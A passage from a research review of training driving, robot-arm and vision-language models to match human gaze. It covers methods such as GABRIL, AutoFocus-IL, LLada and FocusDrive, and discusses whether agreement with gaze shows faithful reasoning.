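| Gaze-modulated dropout | 9.6% | 17.9% |
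| Object dropout, no gaze (OREO) | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| GABRIL with gaze-modulated dropout | 22.7% | 32.7% |

GABRIL's improvement doubles when the false cue is present, as the theory predicts. A comparison with OREO, which hides whole objects at random during training and uses no gaze, makes this more convincing. OREO did as well as GABRIL in the normal games but much worse in the games with the cue. The triplet loss that Biswas and colleagues developed for driving made almost no difference with or without the cue.

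The percentages slightly overstate GABRIL's benefit, because they are measured against scores that the cue had already lowered. In points, GABRIL's improvement was larger with the cue than without it in 10 of the 15 games. Averaged over the games, adding the cue lowered the plain network's score by 30% and GABRIL's by 22%, so gaze training prevented only about a quarter of the loss. In DemonAttack, GABRIL's score still fell from 1,123 to 437.

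Recording gaze for all of the training data may not be necessary. In the two games where the researchers varied how much of the data included gaze, GABRIL still did reasonably well with only 20%.

### Driving scenarios prone to confusion

For driving, the researchers chose the ten of Bench2Drive's 44 tasks that they thought most likely to cause causal confusion. They recorded 20 drives of each in the CARLA simulator, for a total of 200 drives and 71 minutes. An eye tracker under the monitor recorded gaze, and drivers had to keep their eyes on the screen. The researchers discarded any drive in which the driver was distracted or drove poorly, so all the remaining drives reached the destination without a collision.

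The researchers added no artificial cue to these drives. On routes from the training data, GABRIL raised the driving score from 49.7 to 57.9, and the triplet loss raised it to 54.4. On new routes, GABRIL raised it from 17.0 to 25.6, but two older gaze methods did almost as well, with 25.4 and 25.3. One was GRIL, and the other was AGIL, which processes a gaze-masked image alongside the whole one. The researchers trained only one network per method and tested it on a sample of 40 routes, so small differences in score are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

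*GABRIL* also compares activation maps from a few scenes. In one on its project page, the car is about to turn left at a junction. The plain network's map highlights the traffic lights to the side, while GABRIL's highlights the oncoming cars and the light ahead. A light for crossing traffic is a plausible false cue because it tends to turn red shortly before the driver's own light turns green. But as with the triplet loss, a match with gaze is weak evidence when the network was trained to produce it. Changing the side light in the image would better test whether the network relies on it.

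The researchers acknowledge that GABRIL doesn't address misleading cues that lie in time instead of space. If a network continues an action because the driver usually did, no region of the image causes the error, so a gaze mask can't correct it.

### Maps from a vision-language model

Some of the same researchers then tried to do without the eye tracker. *AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses the 200 drives recorded for GABRIL, but replaces the gaze data with a vision-language model's marking of the important objects.

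The vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, first receives 25 frames from a drive. It describes the task, the surroundings and the risks, and lists objects that might appear. An object detector finds those objects in every frame and tracks them. A program splits the drive into stretches during which the same objects stay in view. The vision-language model then receives the first frame of each stretch, along with the objects and the driver's action, and picks the objects that matter for that action. For example, it should keep a pedestrian on the road but drop one on the pavement. Finally, the program places a bell-shaped hill on each chosen object, and adds fainter, wider hills at its positions in the previous four frames.

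The penalty also differs from GABRIL's:

total loss = imitation loss + λ · ‖(1 − g) · ψ²‖

Here ψ is the activity in the last convolutional layer and g is the map of chosen objects. This loss penalises activity outside the marked places but not a lack of activity inside them.

Gong and colleagues made a second version of the drives, with icons along the top of the picture, to test the method against a known false cue. A red circle imitates a brake light, and arrows show the steering direction. The thickness of the arrows shows how hard the driver had just accelerated. Each driving score below comes from 20 test drives.

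| Method | Familiar routes | Familiar, with icons | New routes | New, with icons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 47.8 | 32.8 | 12.2 | 8.8 |
| GRIL (human gaze) | 50.1 | 44.3 | 21.9 | 16.6 |
| AGIL (human gaze) | 53.9 | 33.9 | 28.7 | 21.9 |
| GABRIL (human gaze) | 55.2 | 40.7 | 19.9 | 19.7 |
| AutoFocus-IL | 62.4 | 44.7 | 30.2 | 26.8 |
| AutoFocus-IL, current frame only | 49.8 | 34.9 | 16.0 | 12.6 |

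AutoFocus-IL has the best score in all four settings. Its lead over the best gaze method ranges from 0.4 points on familiar routes with icons to 7.1 on familiar routes without them, and its standard errors are between 2.8 and 3.9 points. Scores can also differ a lot between studies. GABRIL combined with gaze-modulated dropout scored 56.5 on familiar routes in the first paper and 42.3 in this one.

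So a network can do at least as well without human gaze as with it. But AutoFocus-IL changed the penalty as well as the maps, so the comparison doesn't show that machine-made maps are better than gaze. Training with human gaze under AutoFocus-IL's penalty would have separated the effects of the two changes.

The last row of the table is also evidence that how relevant objects are marked matters. When the maps covered only the current frame, the average over the four settings fell from 41.0 to 28.3, compared with 25.4 for plain imitation and 33.9 for GABRIL. Most of the benefit therefore depended on including where the objects had just been. Gong and colleagues suggest that earlier frames make up for objects the detector missed.

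Human gaze should still have an advantage when an object's importance changes suddenly. The vision-language model rates importance only at the start of each stretch. If a pedestrian is on the pavement at that moment, the program drops the pedestrian from the maps. The pedestrian stays off the maps after stepping off the kerb, because the same objects are still in view and no new stretch starts. A driver would probably look at the pedestrian straight away.

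Other work also improves driving without using gaze data. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* adds a loss that uses maps of the relevant parts of the scene to train the attention of CIL++, the camera-only network whose activation maps people couldn't read. In a test in an unfamiliar town with new weather, after training on 55 hours of driving, the loss raised the driving score from 36.5 to 58.2, mainly by reducing infractions. The method uses the maps only in training.

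### Do the networks still rely on the icons?

A network that only copied the icons would drive very badly. AutoFocus-IL scored 26.8 on new routes with icons, against 8.8 for plain imitation, and this is therefore good evidence that the road scene had more influence on its driving. The higher score doesn't show that the icons had less influence, because a network that drives better in general will also score higher when icons are present.

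The drop in score when the icons are added is more informative. On familiar routes, the score fell by 15.1 points for plain imitation, 14.6 for GABRIL and 17.6 for AutoFocus-IL. On new routes the drops were 3.4, 0.2 and 3.4. The only noticeable sign that gaze training helps against the icons is GABRIL's smaller drop on new routes, and with 20 drives per score, that could easily be chance. The theory's prediction of a larger gain under false cues therefore holds clearly in the Atari games but not in driving. This may be because the ten driving tasks were chosen for their natural false cues, so even the version without icons contains some.

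Researchers could test robustness, as defined, more directly by keeping the road scene the same, switching the red circle on and off, and measuring how much the braking changes, but neither paper reports such a test.

Measuring agreement with gaze would have revealed even less. A network's activation map can be brightest on a traffic light while faint activity at the red circle decides when the car brakes. Its agreement score would be high, and the fault would appear only in a test that changes the circle or on a drive where relying on the circle causes problems. But such a test covers only the cue the researchers planted. A network that ignores the icons may still rely on another misleading cue, such as moving off when the lights for crossing traffic change.

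### Penalties on attention weights in robot arms

Two studies from 2026 applied gaze training to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models have attention layers, so the penalty can act on attention weights instead of activations. As in *AEGIS*, the penalty is a KL divergence. It compares the share of gaze on each image patch with the attention weight from the instruction to that patch, taken from the last layer that combines images and text. λ again sets the penalty's strength, and the robot needs no gaze data after training.

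*Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) used gaze predicted by a network. With the gaze penalty, the average success rate across four sets of simulated tasks rose from 82.0% to 90.8%, and the share of predicted gaze that fell in the ten patches with the highest attention weights rose from 19% to 51%.

The robots did best when λ, the weight of the penalty for not matching gaze, was 0.001. At 0.01 they did about as well as without gaze, and at 10 their success rate fell to 41.6%. A stronger penalty should bring attention weights closer to gaze, so agreement with gaze and performance can move in opposite directions here too, as they did when Biswas and colleagues trained on the triplet loss alone.

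In *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recorded real gaze from 20 people during 12,000 demonstrations of steering a robot arm via a screen. Across 18 tasks, gaze training raised the success rate from 48.1% to 58.6%. The gain was 11 percentage points in familiar set-ups and 10 when the researchers moved objects, changed their appearance or added distracting ones. AutoFocus-IL's gains were similarly close with and without icons.

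Unlike the driving studies, both of these compared different target maps under the same penalty. The table gives success rates in per cent for one set of simulated tasks and for six tasks with the real arm.

| Target map | Simulated tasks | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 85.9 | 59.5 |
| Even map | 57.1 | 49.5 |
| Central map | – | 55.5 |
| Gaze predicted from single pictures | 86.3 | – |
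| Gaze predicted from video | 95.5 | 67.2 |
| Same predictor, further trained on recorded gaze | 94.8 | – |
| Recorded human gaze | – | 73.5 |

Pulling attention towards an uninformative map made the robots perform worse than leaving it alone, so the benefit clearly doesn't come from the penalty by itself. Predicted gaze gave a large part of the benefit. Recorded gaze did better still on the real arm, by 6.3 points over 600 trials per map, a difference that chance variation between trials alone is unlikely to explain. Recorded gaze had this advantage even though its maps didn't come entirely from the operator's gaze. The operator saw one camera view at a time, and when a program couldn't transfer the gaze point to one of the other cameras, it used a central map instead. This happened for more than a fifth of the wrist-camera views.

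Human gaze therefore seems to carry some information that a gaze predictor misses, at least when the gaze comes from the person whose movements the robot copies. Nobody has compared human gaze with a vision-language model's choice of objects under the same penalty, so it is still unknown whether human gaze also carries more information than that choice.

On the robot arm, a central map was worse than no map. This matters particularly for driving, because centre bias makes drivers' gaze maps on routine frames close to a central one. Neither *GABRIL* nor *AutoFocus-IL* tested a central map. If a central map also does harm in driving, most of the benefit of gaze training must come from the few frames in which drivers look away from the middle.

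## Models that say where they look and why: W3DA and FocusDrive

AutoFocus-IL used a vision-language model instead of human gaze to choose the objects that matter. Other researchers have kept human gaze, and since 2025 several models have produced a gaze heatmap with a short text that names what a driver would look at and gives a reason. FocusDrive, published in September 2026, names an object and then plans the car's path. A written reason is easier to read than a heatmap, but it goes beyond the eye-tracking data, which record where people look and not why.

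### How W3DA got its reasons

The main dataset with such reasons is W3DA, which Zhou and colleagues built from four gaze datasets. Normal driving comes from DR(eye)VE and Look Both Ways, which recorded 28 drivers on the road. Critical situations come from BDD-A, and accidents come from DADA-2000. W3DA has 69,980 frames from 3,548 videos, about a third of them from each category.

Qwen-VL-Max, a vision-language model, drafted the texts. It received each frame with a greyscale mask showing where people had looked, plus a description of the weather and road. For normal and critical driving, the description also included the car's speed and manoeuvre. Its instructions were to imagine driving, count the regions of attention, name each one and explain why the driver was looking there. Human experts then removed objects that weren't in the scene, added ones the model had missed and corrected reasons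 that didn't fit.

Nobody asked the drivers why they looked where they did. The prompt required every reason to start with "To" and to consider upcoming driving decisions, so even a glance at an advertisement would be given a driving purpose. For accident videos, the prompt could include the type and cause of the coming accident, which the people whose gaze was being explained didn't know when they looked. The experts also adjusted the reasons to fit driving intuition and traffic law, which can make a careless look seem purposeful.

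Suppose a driver looks at a van parked outside a shop. The driver may be checking for pedestrians behind the van or reading the shop's sign, and the gaze map is the same in both cases. An expert would accept the explanation "to watch for pedestrians stepping out", and nothing in the recording could show that it is wrong. In the two thirds of W3DA that come from BDD-A and DADA-2000, each map pools the gaze of several people watching a screen, who may have looked at the same object for different reasons, so the explanation can't be a single driver's reason.

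The reasons in W3DA are therefore good reasons for looking somewhere, but they may not be why anyone actually looked there. A model that reproduces them has learned what a competent commentator would say about a gaze map.

### LLada: a map and a text from one model

LLada, the model that Zhou and colleagues trained on W3DA, starts with an image encoder that turns the frame into a grid of features. A language model, Vicuna-7B, reads these features along with a description of the scene and writes the names and reasons. Its output also contains a special attention marker. The numbers that the language model computes at this marker go to a decoder, which uses them to draw one summary vector from the image features and adds it at every position:

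F′ᵢ = Fᵢ + c(m, F)

Here Fᵢ is the image feature at position i, m is the vector from the marker and c is the summary. Five convolutional layers turn the result into a gaze map. Training penalises errors in the map and the text together, and map errors count twice as much.

The summary is the same at every position, so this step doesn't tie the word "pedestrian" to the pedestrian's location. The text and the map come from the same model, but they can still be inconsistent.

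In normal driving, LLada's maps had a KL divergence of 1.22 from human gaze, compared with 1.98 for ERFNet, the best earlier network on that measure. The correlation rose much less, from 0.56 to 0.58. LLada's training penalises KL divergence directly, which may explain some of the difference. LLada also receives the scene description, which can include the car's manoeuvre, and such information had already helped SCOUT predict gaze.

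The researchers evaluated the texts with measures such as BLEU, which scores from 0 to 1 how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference. LLada scored between 0.38 and 0.44 in the three kinds of driving, while GazeXplain, an earlier model that also produces maps and texts, scored between 0.17 and 0.31. The references are the corrected Qwen drafts, so a model scores higher when it repeats their wording, including stock phrases such as "to maintain a safe distance".

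Zhou and colleagues also found that removing the map task from training made the texts worse on every measure. Adding the names of objects to the training improved the maps, and adding the reasons improved them further. This shows that the tasks share useful information, which is expected because Qwen wrote the texts from the maps, but it isn't evidence that the reasons are true.

### Learning from 80 or 90 examples

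Two studies from 2025 tried to produce similar text from far less data. In *Interpretable Modeling of Driver Attention Shifts with a Vision-Language Model*, Hamid, Akbar and colleagues (2025) picked moments in BDD-A when gaze moved suddenly. GPT-4o drafted a description of each shift, and experts corrected it. The researchers then fine-tuned LLaVA, an open vision-language model, on 80 of these examples. The resulting model outputs text but no gaze map.

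On 81 test examples, the objects LLaVA named matched those in the corrected descriptions with an F1 score of 0.18 without help, 0.29 with one example in the prompt and 0.51 after fine-tuning. Two experts rated 30 of the descriptions from 1 to 5 without knowing which version had written them, and the averages, in the same order, were 1.25, 2.83 and 3.27. Most of the improvement in the ratings came from the single example, which mainly showed the model what kind of answer to give.

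Hamid, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *FSDAM*, added a gaze map. They trained their model on 90 pairs of BDD-A frames, with the two frames in each pair 0.1 to 0.6 seconds apart. For each pair, GPT-4o drafted four sentences covering the scene, the current gaze, the next gaze and the reason. Two experts accepted 52 of the 90 drafts unchanged, made minor edits to 28 and major edits to 8, and had 2 regenerated.

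FSDAM, trained on 90 examples, scored about as well on BDD-A as LLada, trained on 39,642 frames. Both had a correlation of 0.60 with human gaze, and their KL divergences were 1.13 and 1.16. When Hamid and colleagues trained LLada on the same 90 examples, its correlation was only 0.37. FSDAM's correlation fell to 0.54 when it trained on randomly chosen frames, so the choice of frames also mattered. Predicting gaze this well evidently doesn't require a large set of written reasons.

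FSDAM has separate pathways for the heatmap and the text. During training, an extra loss pulls the image features under the predicted gaze towards the text features, but after training, the text pathway doesn't receive the heatmap. A sentence such as "The gaze is focused on the pedestrian" is therefore a second prediction from the same picture and doesn't describe the model's heatmap. In one failure the researchers show, the text mentions a traffic signal and the surrounding vehicles, while the heatmap is brightest on the car in front and the road. They conclude that "textual plausibility alone is not sufficient evidence of faithful reasoning".

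Three experienced drivers rated 30 of FSDAM's reasons and gave them an average of 3.9 out of 5 for causal correctness and 4.7 for relevance to driving. The raters could judge whether a reason made sense, but they couldn't know why the original viewers had looked where they did.

### Checking the named objects against the gaze

*From Scene to Object* found that Qwen-VL-Max sometimes gave W3DA the name of a conspicuous object that nobody had looked at, because it received the picture and the gaze together. In April 2026 the researchers relabelled the data with a newer model, Qwen3.5-Plus, which first had to find the bright spots in a separate gaze map and then name what was there in the picture.

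A segmentation program, SAM3, then outlined each named object, and a filter computed the average gaze inside the outline:

μ = Σ gᵢ · sᵢ / Σ sᵢ

Here gᵢ is the brightness of the gaze map at pixel i, from 0 to 1, and sᵢ is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside. The filter keeps outlines with an average brightness above 0.2. If none qualifies, it keeps the brightest candidate, and it rejects the object only if the gaze there is exactly zero. Smoothing spreads some gaze around every fixation, so an unseen object next to a fixated one can still pass the filter.

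Over 61,656 frames, the average gaze inside the outlines rose from 0.18 with the old descriptions to 0.30 with the new ones. Some of the increase may come from more specific names. If a driver looks at a distant car, the outline for "black hatchback" is small and full of gaze. The outline for "road ahead" is large and mostly without gaze, so that name lowers the average even though it isn't wrong.

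The filter can check what people looked at. It can't check why, and Qwen3.5-Plus also wrote the new reasons.

The researchers trained DualGaze-VLM on the new labels. It draws one map for the whole scene and one for each named object. Each object's map starts from the language model's internal state at the first word of that object's description, which links the name to the place more closely than in LLada. Together, the new labels and this link raised the object maps' correlation with gaze only from 0.404 to 0.417. To counter centre bias, training also weighted errors at the most commonly fixated spot by 0.2 and errors in places where people rarely look by up to 3.

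### FocusDrive: from a named object to a path

*FocusDrive* includes the named object in the sequence that leads to the driving plan. At a junction, for example, the model may write that the car should focus on the red traffic light and refer to the image patch containing it. It may then write that the car should slow down and go straight, and list eight positions for the next four seconds.

The model is a version of Qwen3-VL with about two billion parameters. For planning, it divides the front camera's picture into 34 by 60 patches and treats each patch as something it can "write", alongside ordinary words. At every step it scores all the options in the same way:

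score(word w) = w · h and score(patch j) = pⱼ · h

Here h is the model's current internal state, w is the vector for a word, and pⱼ is a vector computed from the image at patch j. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the model picks patch j, pⱼ becomes its next input, so the model has the visual features of the traffic light available again when it writes the plan.

The planner is trained without human gaze. An automatic risk assessment and Qwen3.7-Plus proposed scenes and objects, then one annotator chose the object that mattered and marked its position. These labels cover 13.1% of the training scenes. Vehicles make up 84% of the chosen objects and pedestrians 3%. The car slows down in 89% of the labelled scenes.

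Training has three stages:

- In a warm-up, the model learns to describe objects and refer to their patches, without any driving plan.
- In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to write the plan and the positions for every training scene, preceded by the focus where the annotator had marked one.
- In reinforcement learning, it writes 16 answers for each scene, and training makes the answers with better paths more likely.

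The last stage compares each answer with the others for the same scene:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average r) / (spread of r + a small constant)

The reward r measures path quality, including collisions, progress and comfort. Suppose the 16 paths score 80 on average and one scores 95. Training then makes the whole answer containing that path more likely, including its stated focus. If the stated focus was a parked van but the path was good for some other reason, training still makes that focus more likely. A penalty for moving away from the supervised model limits this drift, but the reward doesn't measure whether the focus was right.

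### Predicting gaze and planning a path

To test gaze prediction, the researchers trained a separate model on W3DA with the new object labels. Its input is the frame, a scene description and a fixed phrase that ends just before the patch reference. A small network then turns the patch scores at that point into a heatmap. The table shows KL divergence (lower is better) and correlation with human gaze.

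| Model | KL, normal | Correlation, normal | KL, critical | Correlation, critical | KL, accident | Correlation, accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERFNet (no text) | 1.98 | 0.56 | 1.59 | 0.54 | 2.18 | 0.39 |
| LLada | 1.22 | 0.58 | 1.23 | 0.58 | 1.93 | 0.40 |
| FSDAM | 1.41 | 0.58 | 1.22 | 0.59 | 1.84 | 0.44 |
| DualGaze-VLM | 1.23 | 0.61 | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.70 | 0.47 |
| FocusDrive | 1.14 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 1.56 | 0.52 |

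FocusDrive scores best in all six columns, and its lead over DualGaze-VLM in correlation is largest in critical situations. The comparison doesn't include a fixed central map, and this omission matters most for normal driving.

FocusDrive tests its planner on NAVSIM, a benchmark of 12,146 recorded scenes. A simulation follows the planned path for four seconds and scores it from 0 to 100. Other road users move as they did in the recording, whatever the car does. The planner scored 91.1 on both versions of the score, PDMS and the extended EPDMS, and the next best planners scored 90.6 and 89.9 respectively. It was the best at avoiding collisions but made less progress along the route than several others (82.8 in the PDMS comparison, against 88.5 for the best). This is consistent with its focus labels coming mostly from scenes in which the car slows down.

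The researchers also trained versions with a different focus or none. These are the scores before reinforcement learning.

| Version | PDMS | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words, no focus labels | 87.6 | 87.7 |
| Focus as written coordinates | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| Focus as written coordinates, with warm-up | 88.3 | 88.5 |
| Focus as image patch, no warm-up | 88.6 | 88.9 |
| Patch position without its visual features, with warm-up | 88.6 | 88.8 |
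| Focus as image patch, with warm-up | 88.9 | 89.1 |

After reinforcement learning, the full method still scored higher than reasoning in words, by 0.9 points on PDMS and 1.0 on EPDMS. Before reinforcement learning, written coordinates already gave about half of the PDMS gain. The 0.3-point differences for the warm-up and the visual features are small enough that, without repeated training runs, they could be due to chance.

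The version without focus labels also uses a different reasoning format, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the focus. A comparison with a planner that has the same short plan but no stated focus would isolate it. Another useful control would mark the same scenes as risky without naming an object.

### Does the plan depend on the stated focus?

A reader of FocusDrive might conclude that the model predicts human gaze well, that it plans well, and that its plan depends on the focus it outputs. The experiments support the first two conclusions, but each for a different, separately trained model. The researchers didn't compare the planner's focus with human gaze. They also didn't label any test scenes, so they have no measure of how often the planner identifies the right object.

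They didn't test the third claim. Each row in the table above is a separately trained network, so the results show that learning to state a focus can improve a planner. A network might get better at detecting important objects during this training and then plan directly from the picture, with the stated focus as a by-product. The planner always has the whole picture, the car's speed and acceleration, and the navigation command, which may be enough to produce the same path without the stated focus.

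Finding out requires changing only the focus of a finished planner. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) made the same kind of change to the written reasoning of four other driving models, which altered their paths much less than blanking the cameras did. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found no correlation across models between how well they answered causal questions about a scene and how accurately they planned paths, so a good score on one can't replace a test of the other.

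The measure that Manalu and colleagues use would suit FocusDrive:

effect = d(changed meaning) − d(paraphrase)

Here d is how far the path moves from the original. Suppose the planner names a red traffic light and stops. Replacing the light with a parked van, in both the words and the patch reference, moves the end of the path by 6 metres, while rewording "red traffic light" as "red signal" moves it by 1 metre. The change of meaning then accounts for the 5-metre difference. Changing only the words or only the patch reference would show which one the plan relies on.

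If changing the stated focus had a large effect on the driving, the stated focus would be a better explanation, but the car wouldn't be safer. A car that drives through a red light because somebody changed its stated focus depends on that focus too much. A safe planner might still stop because it detects the light in the image, and its stated focus would then explain less of what it does.

The test should also include quiet scenes where the planner outputs no focus. Because the car slows down in 89% of the labelled training scenes, the planner may have learned to slow down after outputting any focus. Inserting a focus on a harmless parked car into these quiet scenes would reveal this. If the car brakes, its plan depends on whether there is a focus, and perhaps hardly at all on which object it is.

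## What agreement with human gaze does and does not show

FocusDrive's stated focus could match human gaze closely and still play no part in its driving plan. Agreement and sound reasoning can come apart in other ways too, and they are easier to find once the argument from one to the other is written out. It has four premises:

1. Human gaze marks what the driver used.
2. What a good driver used is what any sound driver should use.
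3. The network's map shows what the network used.
4. Using the same region means using it for the same reason.

If all four are true, a network whose map matches a good driver's gaze reasons soundly. If each held in 80% of frames, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 41% of frames (0.8⁴).

### Does gaze mark what the driver used?

A driver on a gentle bend may watch the car in front and keep the lane by peripheral vision. The lane markings determine the steering, but the gaze map is dark there, so a network that correctly steers by the markings gets a low score. Drivers can also look at something without seeing it, as with the motorcycles at T-junctions, and the map is then bright on something that had no effect on their decision.

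Even when drivers take in what they look at, they may be looking for different reasons. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (Sarch, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) mentions identifying a target, ruling out a distraction, checking a conclusion and going back to something already seen. A driver may glance at a plastic bag on the road to make sure it isn't an animal, then drive on at the same speed. A network that handles the bag just as well might have an accurate attention map that shows little or no attention to the bag.

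Gaze arguably follows the task closely most of the time, and pooling several drivers' gaze removes many lapses because they differ from driver to driver. But pooling doesn't capture what drivers see with peripheral vision. If nearly all experienced drivers keep their lane without looking directly at the markings, the pooled map will show little gaze there too. Gaze is most reliable as evidence of what drivers use when they have to see something sharply, such as the words on a sign.

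### Should a machine use what a good driver used?

Even good drivers look at some things out of habit or distraction, and a commuter may glance at the same shop every morning. Drivers can also look in only one direction at a time, so before changing lanes they look in the mirror, over the shoulder and ahead again. A car with cameras all round, or with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can monitor the area behind it continuously. Its planner needs to take account of the car in the next lane, but it doesn't need anything that corresponds to a glance in the mirror.

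Sarch and colleagues tested how much a model gains from copying human gaze on tasks other than driving. They recorded gaze in 7,109 trials in which people read charts, counted objects or searched pictures. They then trained a Qwen3-VL model to answer such questions in written steps, each tied to a point in the picture. A larger model wrote the training examples under different rules about the recorded gaze. The agreement score measures how much better the model's points predict human fixations than a uniform map does, so a uniform map scores 0. One half of the human data predicts the other half with a score of 1.97.

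| Training examples | Accuracy | Agreement with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| One step for every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 |
| The same, with gaze taken from other examples | 55.8% | 0.01 |
| Steps for selected fixations only | 62.8% | 0.82 |
| Gaze as a hint, other places allowed | 65.3% | 0.84 |
| No gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 |

Copying every fixation gave the highest agreement in the table, but accuracy was more than 8 points lower than with no gaze. Swapping in gaze from unrelated examples removed nearly all the agreement but did not change accuracy. Part of the accuracy loss probably comes from having to write a step for every fixation rather than from the gaze itself, because models that had learned to do this kept re-examining the same places and sometimes got stuck in loops. Gaze did help a little when the larger model could use it as a hint.

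The premise is better stated in terms of objects instead of glances. A cyclist beside the car matters whether a person or a machine is driving, and a machine that doesn't account for the cyclist is unsafe. This version is convincing, but it makes gaze one of several ways to find the relevant objects. Biswas and colleagues got their best driving score from simulated gaze generated from a ranked list of objects.

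### Does the map show what the network used?

A crash-warning network that reacts to wet roads might still score high on agreement with human gaze if its heatmap is bright on the car that drivers watch. In Kim and Canny's steering network, more than half of the bright areas had no effect on the steering.

One answer is to build a network that can use only the parts of its input that it highlights. *Attentional Bottleneck* (Kim and Bansal, 2020) proposes a driving network of this kind from Waymo, a self-driving car company. It combines attention with an information bottleneck, a restriction meant to let through only the important parts of the input.

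Such a restriction may not be enough. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examine text models in which one part selects some words and another part classifies the text from those words alone. They imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but disappointingly short. If "Iran" is associated with negative reviews in the training data, the selecting part could classify the review as negative because of that word. It could then pass on only "disappointed", because its training rewarded choosing the words people would choose. The classifying part would receive only "disappointed", even though "Iran" had determined the result.

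The selecting part of a driving network might pass on only information about the car in front when it detects a wet road, and the driving part might have learned to brake whenever it receives information about that car. The network's attention map would match drivers' gaze and accurately show what the driving part received.

Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether the pattern of selected words could encode a model's decision. They trained a separate program to guess the decisions of three such models from only the positions of the selected words. On one set of texts, it was right 52% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. As they point out, this shows only that nothing prevents the models from using such a signal, not that they do. A bottleneck still helps, because whatever it blocks can affect the driving only through the choice of region.

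### Does the same region mean the same reason?

Suppose two networks approach a red light at a junction. Both slow down, and both have accurate maps that are bright on the traffic light, where drivers are looking too. One network responds to the red lamp. The other responds to the pole, because drivers in its training recordings usually slowed down at junctions with poles like that. Both networks get the same score for agreement with human gaze, but the one that relies on the pole would slow down needlessly at a green light and drive through a red light hung from a wire.

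Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, gives a minimal version of the problem. Two programs each receive a pair of numbers, a and b:

f(a, b) = b

g(a, b) = 1 if b is not zero, and −1 if it is

The output of both programs depends only on b, so a relevance map gives all the weight to b and none to a. Yet the programs compute different things, so Ambsdorf concludes that similar relevance does not guarantee similar reasoning.

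He studied models that answer a question about a picture and write an explanation, comparing the relevance map for the answer with the one for the explanation. He argues that if two maps stay similar over many complex inputs, it is reasonable to assume similar reasoning, because a counterexample is hard to imagine for complex tasks. It is easier to imagine for driving, since the two networks at the traffic light are a counterexample. More frames don't help if the developer looks only at the maps, because they are bright on the traffic light every time. The networks differ in how they drive at green lights, so varied driving supports the premise only if the developer also compares the actions.

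### When disagreement reveals a fault

A low agreement score can come from a gap in the gaze record, a sensible difference between people and machines, or an inaccurate map of the network's attention. A developer who can rule these out can conclude that the network relied on something drivers didn't look at. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the cue keeps working in the conditions the car will meet.

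Many junctions have two lights for the same lane, one near and one on the far side. If drivers look at the near light and the network uses the far one, its agreement with human gaze is low, but its strategy is adequate unless a lorry blocks the view. A network that relies on the light for crossing traffic also scores low. It will usually set off at about the right time, but it may hit pedestrians at a junction where all the vehicle lights stay red to let them cross.

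In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan compared three networks that detect smiles with 92% to 93% accuracy but have different saliency maps. The brightest point of the map was on the mouth in 84% of pictures for one network and on the nose in 54% for another. For the third, it was on the mouth in 39% and on the nose in 30%. The researchers consider all three networks acceptable, since people also recognise a smile from different parts of the face. They add that a network that relies on the mouth is a poor choice if the people in the pictures are likely to wear face masks.

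Disagreement is most worrying when several viewers look at the same object away from the road centre and the network's map shows little attention there. If the object is a child at the kerb, the developer can erase the child from the picture and see whether the planned speed changes. If the speed stays the same, and a careful driver would have slowed down for the child, the network has missed a hazard.

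### Plausibility as a goal

Jacovi and Goldberg separate plausibility from faithfulness and also argue against pursuing plausibility at all. People explain things for various purposes, such as teaching, assigning blame or persuading. Someone who asks why an AI system made a decision wants to understand the decision, but a system trained to give plausible explanations is trained to persuade.

The two aims conflict when the decision is wrong. If a car brakes hard on an empty stretch of motorway because of a bridge's shadow, a map that highlights the shadow reveals the mistake. A map that highlights a distant lorry instead makes the braking look sensible, which in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms turns an innocent mistake into a lie. They don't object to people judging whether a decision process is plausible, as long as they are given an accurate account of it.

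Faithfulness and agreement with humans can also be in tension. Sun compared three ways of highlighting text. The method that links related phrases did best on most measures, but it still showed a trade-off between one faithfulness measure and agreement with human annotators. For vehicle detectors, Liu and colleagues found almost no relation between faithfulness and agreement with humans from one image to the next.

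The main evidence on the other side comes from *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019). The researchers trained a network to tell from a sentence whether one person or thing views or affects another positively or negatively. Annotators had marked the words that show this, and a KL penalty pulled the network's attention weights towards those words. To measure faithfulness, the researchers found the word whose removal most lowered the network's confidence, then counted how many words a person would have to check, in order of attention weight, before reaching it.

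On one collection of sentences, the count fell from more than 8 to between 2 and 3, so the attention weights had become much more faithful. Training with marked words for only 100 examples was enough to produce most of that drop. On the other collection, people preferred the trained attention weights more often than the untrained ones (35% against 18%, with the rest undecided), but the count was still about 17, worse than a random order would give. Predictions improved by 5 to 8 points on both collections.

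Zhong and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the length of the marked passages. The passages averaged fewer than two words in the first collection and more than four in the second, so the second probably included words the network didn't need. If so, driver gaze is a poor training target, because smoothing and pooling spread each look over a wide area. Marking only the lamp of a traffic light would be more like using the short passages. In language research, *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reports that another study used eye-tracking data to train models to work out what words such as pronouns refer to, mostly without improvement.

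### Training on the yardstick

Goodhart's law is the rule that a measure loses its value once people make it a target. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, apply it to training that rewards agreement with human explanations. They pasted pictures of clothes onto photographic backgrounds and trained networks to name the garment. They also added a false cue that often went with the right answer: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole picture.

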